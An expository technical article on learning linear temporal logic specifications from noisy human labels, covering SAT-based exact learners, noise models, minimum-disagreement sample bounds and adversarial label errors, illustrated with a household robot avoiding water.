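# Learning temporal specifications from human labels that are sometimes wrong

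## Traces, specifications and wrong labels

A temporal specification states precisely how a system should behave over time: which events must happen, which must not, and in what order. Engineers use these specifications to verify software and hardware, and have mostly written them by hand. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) describe this work as notoriously challenging and error-prone, and survey attempts to replace it. The replacement is specification learning, in which a person labels each recorded behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and a program searches for a specification that explains the labels. People make mistakes and disagree with one another, so some of the labels the program learns from are wrong.

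A learned specification often becomes a goal or a reward for a machine. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, cite reinforcement learning work that uses temporal formulas to guide or constrain what a machine learns to do, and *DeepDFA* (2026) recommends the same kind of formula for stating goals and safety constraints in planning. An error in the specification then leads the machine to behave wrongly. For example, if a robot's reward depends on reaching the destination but not on avoiding the puddle, the robot can walk through the puddle and still earn full reward.

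### A robot, a puddle and four traces

Suppose a household robot should reach the goal without stepping in water. A *proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at a given moment. This task needs two propositions, "water" (the robot is standing in water) and "goal" (the robot is at its destination). A *trace* is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the propositions true at that step. A *label* is a person's verdict on a whole trace, positive if the behaviour is acceptable and negative if it is not. The *sample* is the set of labelled traces a learner receives. In the small sample below, a dash marks a step where neither proposition is true.

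| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | goal | positive |
| B | – | water | goal | negative |
| C | – | – | – | negative |
| D | – | goal | water | positive |

In trace D, the robot arrives dry and then steps in a puddle. The English sentence is ambiguous about whether that is allowed. We assume that whoever set the task meant that the robot must stay dry until it arrives and that what happens afterwards does not matter. This reading is the *ground truth*, the specification that correct labels would follow.

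### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". In its original form it describes infinite runs. Recorded behaviours end, and the variant for them is *LTLf*, linear temporal logic on finite traces. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave the rules for deciding whether a formula is true at a given step of a trace:

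- "Next φ", written X φ, is true if there is a following step and φ is true at it. At the last step it is therefore false, whatever φ may be.
- "Eventually φ", written F φ, is true if φ is true at this step or at some later one.
- "Always φ", written G φ, is true if φ is true at this step and at every later one.
- "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, is true if ψ is true at this step or at some later one, and φ is true at every step from this one up to, but not including, that one.

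A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Traces are finite, which changes what some formulas mean. On an infinite run, "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, but on a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ is true at the last step.

The robot's task is (¬water) U goal, where ¬ means "not". This task is shortened from an example in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021), in which the robot must also avoid touching a wall.

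It is easiest to evaluate this formula on trace B by starting at the last step and working backwards. An "until" formula is true at a step if its right-hand side is true there, or if its left-hand side is true there and the whole formula is true at the next step. At step 3 the robot is at the goal, so the formula is true. At step 2 the robot is in water and not at the goal, so the formula is false. At step 1 the robot is dry, but it is not at the goal and the formula is false at step 2, so the formula is false at step 1 too. A trace satisfies the formula only if the formula is true at step 1, so trace B does not satisfy it. On trace D, the formula is false at step 3, true at step 2 because the robot is at the goal, and true at step 1 because the robot is dry and the formula is true at step 2. Trace D therefore satisfies the formula, and the puddle at step 3 doesn't change this because the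 robot has already reached the goal.

### The task as an automaton

A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one step at a time. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) lists its parts: an alphabet (the possible combinations of true propositions), a set of states, an initial state, a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and step, and a set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. A DFA with three states is enough for the robot.

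| Current state | goal true | water true, goal false | neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| travelling (initial) | arrived | failed | travelling |
| arrived (accepting) | arrived | arrived | arrived |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Trace B moves the automaton from "travelling" to "failed" at step 2, and the automaton stays there. Trace C leaves the automaton in "travelling", which is not an accepting state, so the automaton rejects the trace of a robot that stays dry but never reaches the goal. The robot still succeeds if the goal is wet, because "until" requires dryness only before the goal.

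Not every automaton can be translated back into an LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has an even number of steps", a property that an automaton can express but no LTLf formula can. A program that searches for automata therefore has a larger class to search than one that searches for formulas. The word *specification* covers both automata and formulas.

### Size, loss and ambiguity

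The *size* of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. For example, (¬water) U goal has size four because its subformulas are water, ¬water, goal and the formula itself. Neider and Roy give the example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has size six because G q occurs twice but counts once. Bathie and colleagues instead count the nodes in the formula's syntax tree, which gives eight for Neider and Roy's example, so sizes from different papers are not directly comparable.

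Without a limit on formula size, the learning problem is trivial as long as no trace carries both labels. One can describe the first step at which each positive trace differs from each negative trace, then combine these descriptions into one huge formula that agrees with every label. Gaglione and colleagues spell out this construction and reasonably dismiss the result as unhelpful to anyone who wants a concise description. Learners search for small formulas instead. On the four traces above, no formula smaller than (¬water) U goal agrees with all the labels.

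*Loss* measures how badly a specification fits a sample:

loss = (number of traces whose label the specification contradicts) ÷ (number of traces in the sample)

An *exact learner* returns only specifications with loss zero. A *tolerant learner* may return one with a higher loss, in many cases up to a *threshold*, κ, that the user sets. Loss is measured against the given labels, which may be wrong. If someone marks trace D negative by mistake, the ground truth has a loss of 0.25, while the formula (F goal) ∧ (G ¬water), "reach the goal and never touch water", has a loss of zero.

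Tolerating contradicted labels can also cause problems. With the same four correct labels and κ set to 0.25, a formula may contradict one of them. The smallest formulas within the threshold are now F goal, which lets the robot wade, and X goal, which requires it to be at the goal at step 2. Both have size two, each contradicts one label, and nothing in the sample favours one over the other. This is *ambiguity*, where several non-equivalent specifications explain the labels about equally well.

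Wrong labels make ambiguity worse, but it exists even when every label is correct. Without trace D, the remaining three traces fit both readings of the robot's task. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that for most fragments of LTL (versions of the logic restricted to some of its operators), a finite set of correctly labelled traces cannot always settle which formula is meant. Its simplest case is "eventually p" against "p within the first n steps". The two formulas agree on every trace in a finite sample once n exceeds the length of the longest trace. Capping formula size removes this obstacle, since a fixed set of propositions then gives only finitely many rivals to rule out. Ruling them out can still take more traces than anyone is willing to label.

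### Four ways for the data to be wrong

The simplest fault is a flipped label, where the trace is accurate but the person labels it incorrectly. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, gave this fault its standard mathematical form. A reliable process draws each example, and the learner sees the opposite of the correct label with probability η, the *error rate*, independently for each example. They require η to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

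A second fault is contradiction, as when two people see trace D and one marks it positive and the other negative. If there is a single ground truth, one of the labels is wrong, though the sample does not show which. The people may also have different rules in mind, and each may have labeled the trace correctly by their own rule. The usual statement of the learning problem excludes contradictions. Gaglione and colleagues assume that no trace is both positive and negative, and Bathie and colleagues take two disjoint sets of traces as input. This assumption matters because a specification classifies each trace as either positive or negative, so no specification of any size has zero loss on a sample that contains a contradiction.

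The other two faults are in the trace. First, a recording may lose or garble part of what happened. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) lists sensor faults, measurement errors and data loss among the causes, and notes that earlier methods mostly assume intact traces. Second, a detector may get a single proposition wrong at a single step. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) studies this fault. The "labels" in its title are the sets of propositions that the sensors report at each step, not a person's verdicts.

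Label errors and trace errors can produce identical data. If the water sensor fails at step 2 of trace B but the person watching sees the splash, the record matches trace A but has a correct negative verdict, and two people appear to contradict each other. A learner that sees only the sample cannot tell whether the sensor failed or the people disagreed. Angluin and Laird also kept the two kinds of error separate because noise in the examples themselves changes the population the learner sees, and a rule that does well on the altered population may not do well on the real one. The methods in the following sections address the first two faults, flipped and contradictory labels, and mostly assume that the traces are accurate.

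### Random and systematic error

Angluin and Laird's model produces *random error*, in which chance flips a label independently of the trace and of the other labels. *Systematic error* depends on the trace. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) defines the three types of label noise used in the wider classification literature. Noise is "completely at random" if the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example, "at random" if it depends only on the correct label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the example's features. If a supervisor sometimes rejects good runs but never passes a bad one, the errors are "at random". Because the trace determines its own correct label, these errors also depend on the trace and so count as systematic error.

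People can make both nearly random labeling errors, such as a slip of the finger, and systematic ones, such as those caused by misreading an instruction. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error and ambiguity among the causes of corrupted labels.

A hypothetical sample of 1,000 robot traces shows what difference this makes. In 100 of them, as in trace D, the robot arrives dry and gets wet afterwards. A person who believes that the robot must never touch water rejects all 100 and labels the rest correctly, for an error rate of 10%. The misreading, (F goal) ∧ (G ¬water), has a loss of zero and the ground truth has a loss of 0.10, so no learner that selects on fit alone will choose the ground truth. If 10% of the labels are instead flipped at random, the ground truth again has a loss of about 0.10. The misreading now has a loss of about 0.18,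 because it contradicts about 90 correct labels on the D-like traces and about 90 wrong labels elsewhere. The ground truth therefore fits the sample better than the misreading does, although the error rate is the same.

Experiments with automata show a similar gap between random and systematic errors. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner that queries a faulty source builds an automaton closer to the truth than the source is. It did when random flips affected fewer than about 0.25% of the answers. When the errors followed a counting rule, the learned automaton was on average further from the truth than the source, even in the group where the rule affected fewer than 0.05% of the answers.

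## What a wrong label does to a learner that must fit every example

A single wrong label makes an exact learner rule out the ground truth, because the ground truth disagrees with that label. Depending on which label is wrong and on the rest of the sample, the learner may then search forever, return a formula made longer by exceptions, or return a short formula that is plausible but incorrect.

The best-known exact learner for temporal formulas comes from *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018). It uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical constraints, to find a formula that makes no mistakes on the examples. Gavran (2022) notes in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* that the method therefore "does not assume any noise present in the sample".

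### The search by increasing size

For each formula size n, starting at 1, the learner builds a Boolean problem that has a solution exactly when some formula of size n agrees with every label. It raises n by one until the solver finds a solution, then reads the formula off that solution and stops. Because the learner tries sizes in increasing order, no smaller formula agrees with every label.

Neider and Gavran designed the method for infinite runs that end in a repeating loop. Gaglione and colleagues adapted it to finite traces, and this description follows their version. The unknown formula has n distinct subformulas, numbered so that each has a higher number than its parts and the whole formula is number n. Some variables record each subformula's proposition or main operator. Others record which lower-numbered subformulas are its left and right parts. The rest hold the truth value of each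 subformula at each step of each trace.

Constraints relate these variables to each other. Each subformula must be exactly one proposition or operator, and number 1 must be a proposition. The truth values must follow the rules of the logic, so if number 4 is "2 until 3", its values depend on those of numbers 2 and 3. The labels add the last constraint, which is that number n must be true at the first step of every positive trace and false at the first step of every negative one.

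For the robot's four traces and n = 4, this comes to 100 variables: 40 for what the subformulas are (two propositions and eight operators to choose from), 12 for their parts, and 48 for truth values. If the solver settles on (¬water) U goal, it fills in these values for trace B, where the robot wades to the goal:

| Subformula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: water | false | true | false |
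| 2: ¬water | true | false | true |
| 3: goal | false | false | true |
| 4: (¬water) U goal | false | false | true |

Number 4 is false at step 1 of trace B, which agrees with the trace's negative label. If someone had marked the trace positive, that entry would have to be true, and the solver could not choose this formula.

The Boolean problem grows with the cube of the formula size and the cube of the trace length in Neider and Gavran's bound. Bathie and colleagues note that the learning problem is NP-complete even for restricted versions of the logic, so a clever encoding is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether.

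Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, use the same loop with a different encoding. Their solver looks for an alternating automaton, a machine that can place several requirements on the rest of a trace at once. The variables record which subformulas must hold at which steps, starting with the whole formula at step 1 of each positive trace and its negation at step 1 of each negative trace. They also call their approach exact and assume that no trace is both positive and negative.

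### Opposite labels on one trace

If one person marks trace D positive and another marks it negative, no formula of any size fits both labels. The loop stops only when the solver succeeds, so the learner keeps raising the formula size n until it runs out of time or memory. Neider and Gavran prove that their search ends only for samples without contradictions. Exact learners of automata cannot fit a contradictory sample either.

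A program can easily find contradictions by comparing traces before the search starts, but someone still has to decide what to do with them. Contradictions are common when people check each other's work. If two people label a trace independently and each errs at random 5% of the time, they disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. With 100 traces, the chance that they never disagree is about 0.005%. Discarding the disputed traces helps a great deal, raising the chance that no wrong label remains to (1 − 0.05²)^100, or about 78%. But this calculation assumes that errors are random. If two people misread the rule in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label, and comparing their labels won't reveal the error.

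### Formulas padded with exceptions

When no trace carries both labels, a formula that fits every example can always be built from the first differences between traces. At the first step where a positive trace u differs from a negative trace v, some proposition is true in one and false in the other. That proposition or its negation, placed behind enough "next" operators to reach the step, is true on u and false on v. Joining these formulas with "and" for every negative trace gives a conjunction that is true on u and false on all the negative traces. Joining the conjunctions for all the positive traces with "or" gives the full formula.

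If u is the beginning of v, the two traces match at every step they share, so the formula has to distinguish them by length. Putting k "next" operators in front of "true" does this, because the resulting formula holds only on traces with more than k steps.

Gaglione and colleagues put the size of the finished formula on the order of the square of the number of traces times the length of the longest trace. For 50 positive and 50 negative traces, the formula joins 2,500 comparisons with 2,499 connectives. Camacho and McIlraith use a cruder construction to show that their own search ends. Their formula spells out the traces step by step, so it is little more than a copy of the sample.

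The search usually doesn't have to go that far. The ground truth can always be made to fit every label by adding an exception for each wrong one, either "or exactly this trace" or "and not exactly this trace". The smallest fitting formula is therefore no larger than the ground truth plus one trace description per error.

Even one wrong label can force the learner to choose a larger formula than the true one. Suppose the examples are the eight possible traces of three steps over one proposition p, and the ground truth is the formula p, which has size one and means that p is true at the first step. If someone wrongly rejects the trace in which p is true, then false, then true again, p no longer fits the labels. The formula p ∧ G(X p → p), of size five, does fit. It means that p is true at the first step and never becomes true directly after a step where it was false, which a reader could easily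 mistake for an intended rule.

An exact learner can manage when the formula grows from size one to size five, but may not when it grows from five to ten. Camacho and McIlraith's learner needed significantly more computation for formulas larger than eight, and Bathie and colleagues could not enumerate all formulas much beyond size eight (by their slightly different count). A few wrong labels can therefore make the smallest fitting formula too large to find before the learner times out. When Gaglione and colleagues flipped up to 5% of the labels in each sample, Neider and Gavran's learner timed out on 124 of 148 samples, up from 36. A faster exact learner would find larger formulas, but they would still misclassify every mislabelled trace.

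### A short formula that fits and is wrong

A time-out at least tells the user that something is wrong. With a small sample, there may be no such warning.

In an example from ten Cate and colleagues, the ground truth is p ∧ X p, "p now and p next". Write {p} for a step where p is true and {} for a step where it is false. The sample has one positive trace, {p}{p}, and two negative traces, {}{p} and {p}{}. It *uniquely characterises* the ground truth among formulas built from two propositions, p and q, with only "next" and "and", meaning that every formula in this class that fits the sample is equivalent to the ground truth. Any exact learner confined to the class must therefore find the ground truth or an equivalent formula.

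Now flip the second label, so that {}{p} is positive. X p, "p next", fits all three labels. It is also the only formula in the class that does. Each formula in the class is a list of demands that some proposition be true at some step, and {}{p} can meet only the demand for p at step 2. The sample now identifies the wrong formula as firmly as it identified the right one before. The other possible flips are no better:

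| Wrong label | Labels of {p}{p}, {}{p}, {p}{} | A formula that fits |
|---|---|---|
| none | positive, negative, negative | p ∧ X p |
| {p}{p} | negative, negative, negative | X X p |
| {}{p} | positive, positive, negative | X p |
| {p}{} | positive, negative, positive | p |

Nothing about X p looks suspicious, since its loss is zero and its size is two, smaller than the ground truth's size of three. But it accepts every trace in which p is false at step 1 and true at step 2. If a coin toss decided p at each step, a quarter of all traces with at least two steps would fit this pattern.

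Neider and Gavran's learner searches a larger class of formulas, with all the usual operators. In that class, even the three correct labels are not enough to identify the ground truth, because G p ("always p") also fits them and is smaller. After the flip, the smallest formula that fits is again X p. The learner would return a wrong formula with zero loss from either sample.

A better choice of traces offers only limited protection against this. With at least two propositions and ordinary finite traces, ten Cate and colleagues found only six sets of operators, along with their subsets, for which every formula has a finite, uniquely characterising sample. None of the six contains "until", which the robot's rule uses, and none contains both "and" and "or". Where such samples exist, they protect the user only if the labels are correct. A weaker guarantee that they discuss, the *characteristic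 sample*, also requires correct labels. From such a sample, one particular learner finds the ground truth and keeps it however many more correctly labelled traces arrive.

Short formulas can mislead even when every label is correct. Camacho and McIlraith tested their learner on a planning problem in which an agent assembles and ships five orders, and each of four behaviours ships them in its own fixed sequence. Most of the learned formulas had size three, and they separated one behaviour from the others very well without describing it. One formula with a full score specified only that order 5 stays unshipped until a certain number of stacks is available. That is enough to recognise the behaviour, but as a goal for a robot it would leave out nearly everything that mattered. A small formula with zero loss is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right or that the learner has found the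 rule behind them.

### The chance of a sample without errors

If errors are independent and occur at rate η, the probability that all m labels in a sample are correct is (1 − η)^m. An exact learner can return the ground truth only if every label is correct, so it succeeds with at most this probability.

| Error rate | 10 labels | 40 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 13% |
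| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% | 0.003% | less than 0.000001% |

At an error rate of 5%, a set of fourteen or more labels is more likely than not to contain a mistake. More labelled traces rule out more of the wrong formulas, but each new label is another chance to rule out the right one. The table does not apply to systematic errors. Someone who misreads the rule may label a thousand traces correctly if the misreading doesn't affect them, and then mislabel every trace it does affect.

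Asking for very few labels might reduce the risk of including a wrong one. In one of Camacho and McIlraith's experiments, the learner proposes a formula, and an oracle either accepts it or answers with a labelled trace on which the formula is wrong. The learner needed only 5 to 11 such traces for each of six small formulas. At an error rate of 5%, ten labels have a 60% chance of all being correct, compared with 0.6% for 100 labels.

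Their oracle, however, was a program that knew the target formula. If a person took its place and mislabelled one trace, the procedure could never succeed. Every later proposal would have to agree with the wrong label, so none could be the target formula, and a person who made no further mistakes would reject them all. The person might eventually respond with the same trace, this time labelled correctly, and the sample would then contain a contradiction.

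### What the 2018 experiments tested

Neider and Gavran added what they called noise to their test data, but they did not change any labels. They started from nine formula patterns common in software verification, generated random runs, and sorted each run into the positive or negative set by checking it against the pattern. The noise was one extra proposition that does not appear in the pattern. This tests whether a learner can ignore irrelevant information, but it gives no evidence about wrong labels, because the checking program labeled every run correctly.

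When some labels are wrong, the extra proposition could do harm because it gives the learner more formulas of each size to choose from, and one of them may happen to single out the mislabelled run.

Neider and Gavran's tests covered 192 samples, each containing between 5 and 500 runs of ten steps. The SAT-based learner often timed out on samples with more than about 200 runs, even though every label was correct.

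A second learner addresses this problem by running the SAT search on small subsets, then combining the resulting formulas in a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. In the best setting, each subset has three positive and three negative runs. The second learner finished all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the first learner's, though about 70% were the same size.

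The second learner's finished tree reproduces every wrong label, although its small searches make it look more robust to them. At an error rate of 5%, six labels are all correct 74% of the time, and Neider and Gavran noticed that one of the small searches often found the target formula itself. But the learner keeps collecting formulas until they separate every positive run from every negative one, and it favours runs that its formulas still get wrong, which would include the mislabelled ones. Neider and Gavran also switched off pruning, which usually cuts back branches that serve only a few examples, because they wanted the tree to classify the whole sample correctly.

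Exact learning makes sense when a machine supplies the labels. Neider and Gavran also studied a protocol by which computers in a network elect a leader. Some orderings of the messages leave the computers committed to different leaders. They took 20 runs of a faulty ordering and 20 of a sound one. The ordering that produced each run determined its label, so no label depended on human judgement. The learner returned a formula of size four: computer 1 receives no message from computer 2 until it has committed to a leader. This was exactly the difference between the two orderings.

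In Gavran's later system, LTLTalk, a user describes a robot's task in words and demonstrates it once, and a SAT-based search finds several formulas that fit. The user then approves or rejects simulated behaviours until one formula is left. A single mistaken answer can eliminate the formula the user had in mind.

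## How many labels are needed when some are wrong

An exact learner discards the correct specification as soon as one label contradicts it. A tolerant learner can keep it by choosing, from a fixed set of candidates, the specification that contradicts the fewest labels. In 1988 Angluin and Laird proved that this principle, known as *minimum disagreement*, works for any finite set of candidates as long as the errors are random, and they calculated how many labels are enough. The candidates can be temporal formulas up to a given size. The MaxSAT learner in the next section is one program that applies the principle.

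### Why the ground truth fits best

Let e be a candidate's true error, the probability that it disagrees with the ground truth about a randomly drawn trace. The candidate can contradict a label in two ways. It may be wrong about a trace that has a correct label, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or it may be right about a trace that has a wrong label, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. If the candidate and the label are both wrong, they agree. The candidate's expected loss is therefore

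e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

The ground truth has e = 0, so its expected loss is η. If η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so every candidate with a true error above zero has a higher expected loss. In the earlier sample of 1,000 robot traces, e and η are both 0.1 for the misreading "reach the goal and never touch water", and the formula gives 0.18, which matches the loss counted there.

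Random errors also don't change how the candidates rank by expected loss. Of two wrong candidates, the one closer to the ground truth has the lower expected loss, so the principle still makes sense when the ground truth formula is too large to be in the set.

Label errors narrow the gap between a candidate's expected loss and the ground truth's. A candidate with a true error of 0.1 exceeds the ground truth's expected loss by 0.08 when η is 0.1, but only by 0.02 when η is 0.4. In a small sample, chance can easily reverse a gap of 0.02.

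### From the gap to a number of labels

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A candidate is *bad* if its true error is greater than ε, which means its expected loss is more than η + s, where s = ε(1 − 2η). The ground truth's expected loss is η. A bad candidate can have the lowest sample loss only if the ground truth's sample loss is at least η + s/2 or some bad candidate's sample loss is at most η + s/2. In either case, a sample loss differs from its expected value by at least s/2.

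Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed share strays by chance, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−ms²/2) for one candidate and m independent labels. For N candidates the probabilities add up to at most N times as much. Angluin and Laird require each one to be at most δ/(2N), which gives

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) ÷ (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With at least m labels, the candidate specification that contradicts the fewest of them has a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

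If every label is correct, a bad candidate agrees with all m labels with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, so an exact learner needs only ln(N/δ) ÷ ε labels.

To see what these formulas mean in practice, take all temporal formulas of size up to five, built from three propositions and eight operators. Written out as in the SAT search, such a formula is a list of at most five lines, each with one of eleven symbols and references to at most two of the four or fewer lines before it. That leaves at most 11 × 4 × 4 = 176 possibilities for a line, so N is at most 176⁵, or about 169 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the results are:

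| Error rate | Gap s | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact learner) | – | 290 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 9,200 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 23,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 148,000 |

At ten seconds per trace, 9,200 labels would take one person about 26 hours, and 148,000 would take more than 400.

The number of candidates, N, affects the number of labels needed much less than the gap does, because N appears only inside a logarithm. Allowing formulas of size ten instead of five raises the limit on N from about 10¹¹ to about 10²⁹, but at η = 0.1 the number of labels needed grows only from 9,200 to 22,400.

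The learner doesn't use η, since it only counts contradictions. The user needs an upper limit on η to decide how many labels to collect, and Angluin and Laird give a procedure for finding one. It relies on the lowest loss among the candidates, which is close to η in a large enough sample. The user first guesses that η is at most 1/4, and accepts the guess if the lowest loss is below 1/8. Otherwise the user collects more labels, raises the guess to 3/8 and accepts that if the lowest loss is below 5/16. Each further round halves the distance between the guess and one half. A limit well above η can greatly increase the number of labels required. If the true rate is 0.2, the procedure will probably stop at 3/8, and the bound on the number of labels is almost six times as large for 3/8 as for 0.2.

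### Why fewer labels are usually enough

The bound holds for every ground truth in the set and for every way of drawing traces. It is large partly because it has to cover all these cases and partly because the arithmetic used to derive it is loose.

The figure of 176⁵ is a large overcount. The first line of the list has no earlier lines to refer to, so it must be a proposition, and the second can refer only to the first. If four of the eight operators take one argument and four take two, the five lines have 3, 11, 27, 51 and 83 possibilities. Their product is about 3.8 million, roughly 45,000 times smaller than 176⁵. Using this smaller count reduces the number of labels needed at η = 0.1 only to 5,900.

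The factor ε² matters more. Angluin and Laird report that Laird had already found a better bound, which depends on ε instead. One can get such a bound by comparing each rival with the ground truth only on the traces where the two differ. On all other traces they contradict exactly the same labels, so errors there cancel out. The rival fits as well as the ground truth only if at least half of the labels on the differing traces are wrong. For a rival with true error e, a standard calculation (the Chernoff bound) limits the probability of this to

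[1 − e(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))]^m

With N = 176⁵ again, this argument shows that about 720 labels are enough at η = 0.1, 2,150 at 0.25 and 14,300 at 0.4. At η = 0 it gives 290, the same number as for the exact learner. If we also use the smaller count of formulas, about 450 labels are enough at η = 0.1, a twentieth of the original figure.

The same dependence on ε holds much more generally. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, minimum disagreement needs on the order of d ÷ (ε(½ − η)²) labels, up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of traces that the candidates can sort into acceptable and unacceptable in every possible way, and it is at most log₂ N.

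Experiments may need even fewer labels, because most wrong formulas are wrong about many traces. With 100 labels and η = 0.1, a formula that is wrong about half of all traces has less than a one in four billion chance of fitting the labels as well as the ground truth does. Even among 3.8 million such formulas, it is unlikely that any would. For a formula that is wrong about only 10% of traces, the chance is at most 1.7%, so with a few dozen such formulas there could be a real risk that one fits as well as the ground truth. The bounds treat every wrong formula as nearly right, but the actual number of nearly right formulas depends on the ground truth and on how the traces were collected.

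Near misses may also be the formulas that matter most. If the robot arrives dry and then gets wet in 1% of runs, the misreading in the robot example is wrong about only 1% of traces, so a guarantee with ε = 0.1 does not rule it out. Excluding it requires an ε below 0.01. At η = 0.1 and N = 176⁵, that takes about 920,000 labels by Angluin and Laird's bound and about 7,200 by the sharper one. Someone who suspects this misreading would do better to collect more runs in which the robot arrives dry and then gets wet than to label thousands of random ones.

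### When the errors are concentrated on some traces

The theorem assumes the same error rate for every trace. If the rate varies, only the traces that a rival specification and the ground truth classify differently affect the comparison between them. Each of these traces adds to the rival's excess expected loss in proportion to 1 − 2η(x), where η(x) is the error rate on trace x. The ground truth is therefore sure to have the lowest expected loss if the error rate is below one half on every trace, but not if only the average is below one half.

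Angluin and Laird show that a wrong rule can have a lower expected loss than the ground truth even when the average error rate is below 50%. Their example has two items, a and b, both of which the ground truth accepts. Item a appears 10% of the time and is mislabeled in 60% of cases. Item b appears 90% of the time and is mislabeled in 48% of cases. The ground truth has an expected loss of 49.2%, equal to the average error rate, while a rule that accepts only b has an expected loss of 47.2%.

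The error rates in that example are close to one half, but unequal rates can mislead the learner at a much lower average. Suppose a cautious supervisor never passes a bad run but rejects 60% of the good ones. If 30% of runs are good, 18% of the labels are wrong, and the ground truth has an expected loss of 0.18. The formula water ∧ ¬water rejects every trace, so it contradicts only the positive labels, which make up 12% of the sample. Its expected loss is 0.12, which makes the best-fitting specification one that no behaviour can satisfy.

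If the supervisor rejects fewer than half of the good runs, the ground truth has the lowest expected loss whenever it is among the candidates. When it is too large to be included, unequal error rates can still change which of the other candidates has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the supervisor rejects 30% of good runs and passes no bad ones. One candidate is too strict and wrongly rejects 5% of all traces, while another is too lax and wrongly accepts 4%. The strict candidate exceeds the ground truth's expected loss by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and the lax one by 0.04, so the learner selects the strict one even though it misclassifies more traces.

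A consistent misreading of the rule is the extreme case, with an error rate of 100% on some traces and zero on the rest. Every label is correct for the misread rule, so Angluin and Laird's theorem applies with that rule as the target. Collecting more labels makes the learner more likely to return that rule or one close to it. Estimating η from the lowest loss doesn't reveal the mistake, because the misread rule fits every label.

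Sharing the labeling among several people can help, depending on how many of them misread the rule. If each trace goes to a randomly chosen person and 30% of the group share the same misreading, the error rate on the affected traces is 30% and the ground truth still fits the labels best. If 60% share it, the misreading fits better than the ground truth. The section on how people mislabel traces covers the evidence on whether people's errors are spread out or concentrated.

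### When someone places the errors to do the most harm

Random error, even at a rate of 40%, only increases the number of labels needed, because most of it falls on traces where a given rival specification and the ground truth agree. An adversary who can choose which labels to flip would target the traces where they differ. Flipping half of the labels on those traces is enough to make the rival fit as well as the ground truth. For a rival with a true error of 0.1, that is 5% of all labels.

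The best-known result on adversarial error uses a slightly different model, in which the adversary may replace a randomly chosen share η of the examples with any traces and labels. Angluin and Laird note that the ground truth then contradicts at most a share η of the examples, while a bad candidate contradicts at least ε(1 − η). Minimum disagreement can distinguish them if η is less than ε/(1 + ε). Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no other method can tolerate a larger share, regardless of its running time or the number of examples.

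The four robot traces are enough to reproduce the proof. In trace A the robot reaches the goal dry, in B it wades there, in C it never arrives, and in D it arrives dry and then steps in a puddle. Suppose the ground truth is either the robot's rule, (¬water) U goal, or G F goal, which requires the robot to be at the goal at the last step. Both formulas accept A and reject C. The robot's rule accepts D and rejects B, while G F goal accepts B and rejects D.

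Let 90% of acceptable runs be A and 90% of unacceptable runs be C. The ground truth determines which of B and D makes up the other 10% of each group. An adversary controls one example in eleven. If the robot's rule is the ground truth, the adversary adds B to the runs marked acceptable and D to those marked unacceptable. If G F goal is the ground truth, it adds D to the first group and B to the second. In both cases, the runs marked acceptable are 9/11 A, 1/11 B and 1/11 D, and the runs marked unacceptable are 9/11 C, 1/11 B and 1/11 D, so no number of labels is enough to tell which rule is true. The adversary's share of 1/11, about 9%, equals ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1.

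Kearns and Li also show that a learner can use a threshold if the error rate η is below ε/4. With enough examples, any candidate that contradicts at most a share ε/2 of the positive labels and at most ε/2 of the negative labels is, with high probability, accurate to within ε on both kinds of trace. For ε = 0.1, the threshold is 5% and the error rate must be below 2.5%. Their proof requires about 7,100 examples of each kind for the 176⁵ formulas.

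Having both kinds of label is important even when the errors are random. Suppose a learner sees only runs marked acceptable, a few of them wrongly, and knows only an upper limit on the error rate. Kearns and Li show that for almost any set of candidates, it can tolerate an error rate of no more than ε/(1 + ε), the same limit as for adversarial errors. With both kinds of label, a learner can tolerate random errors at any rate below one half.

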